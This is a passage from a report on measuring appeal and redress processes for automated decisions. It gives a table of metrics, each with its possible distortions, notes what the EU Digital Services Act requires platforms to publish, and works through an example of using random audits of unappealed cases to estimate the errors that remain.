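A deployer should therefore publish a figure for every link in the chain, together with an estimate of the errors that never entered it.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice reached | Share of people with an adverse decision who received a usable notice | Counting letters sent instead of letters received |
| Take-up | Appeals as a share of the decisions that people could appeal | Leaving out how many decisions nobody could appeal |
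| Overturn rate | Share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changed | Mixing in default decisions |
| Time | Median and slowest tenth, from the appeal to the payment or restored account | Leaving out cases that are still open |
| Decisions carried out | Share of rulings for the person that the deployer has carried out | Counting a promise to act as action |
| Repeat errors | Wrong decisions from a cause that the deployer had reported as fixed | Giving the same fault a new name |
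| Errors left | Share of wrong decisions in a random sample of unappealed cases | Re-reading the file without looking for new evidence |

Parts of this are already law for online platforms in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must publish the number of disputes that went to outside bodies, the outcomes, the median time to resolve them, and the share of those bodies' decisions that the platforms carried out. Eder and colleagues point out that regulators can compare these figures with the dispute bodies' own. The Act does not require an equivalent figure for errors that remain in decisions nobody appealed.

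Deployers should break the measures down by group where the numbers are large enough, because a single average hides groups that rarely appeal. Agarwal and colleagues stress that appeal counts can't show whether a system discriminates, so deployers need a separate comparison of how the system treats each group.

The last measure can distinguish the two agencies whose overturn rates fell to 18% and 23%. In a random sample of 1,000 unappealed refusals, auditors would expect to find about 74 errors at the agency whose reviewers got worse and about 37 at the one that halved its mistakes. The first agency would also have to audit a sample of rejected appeals to learn that its reviewers had got worse.
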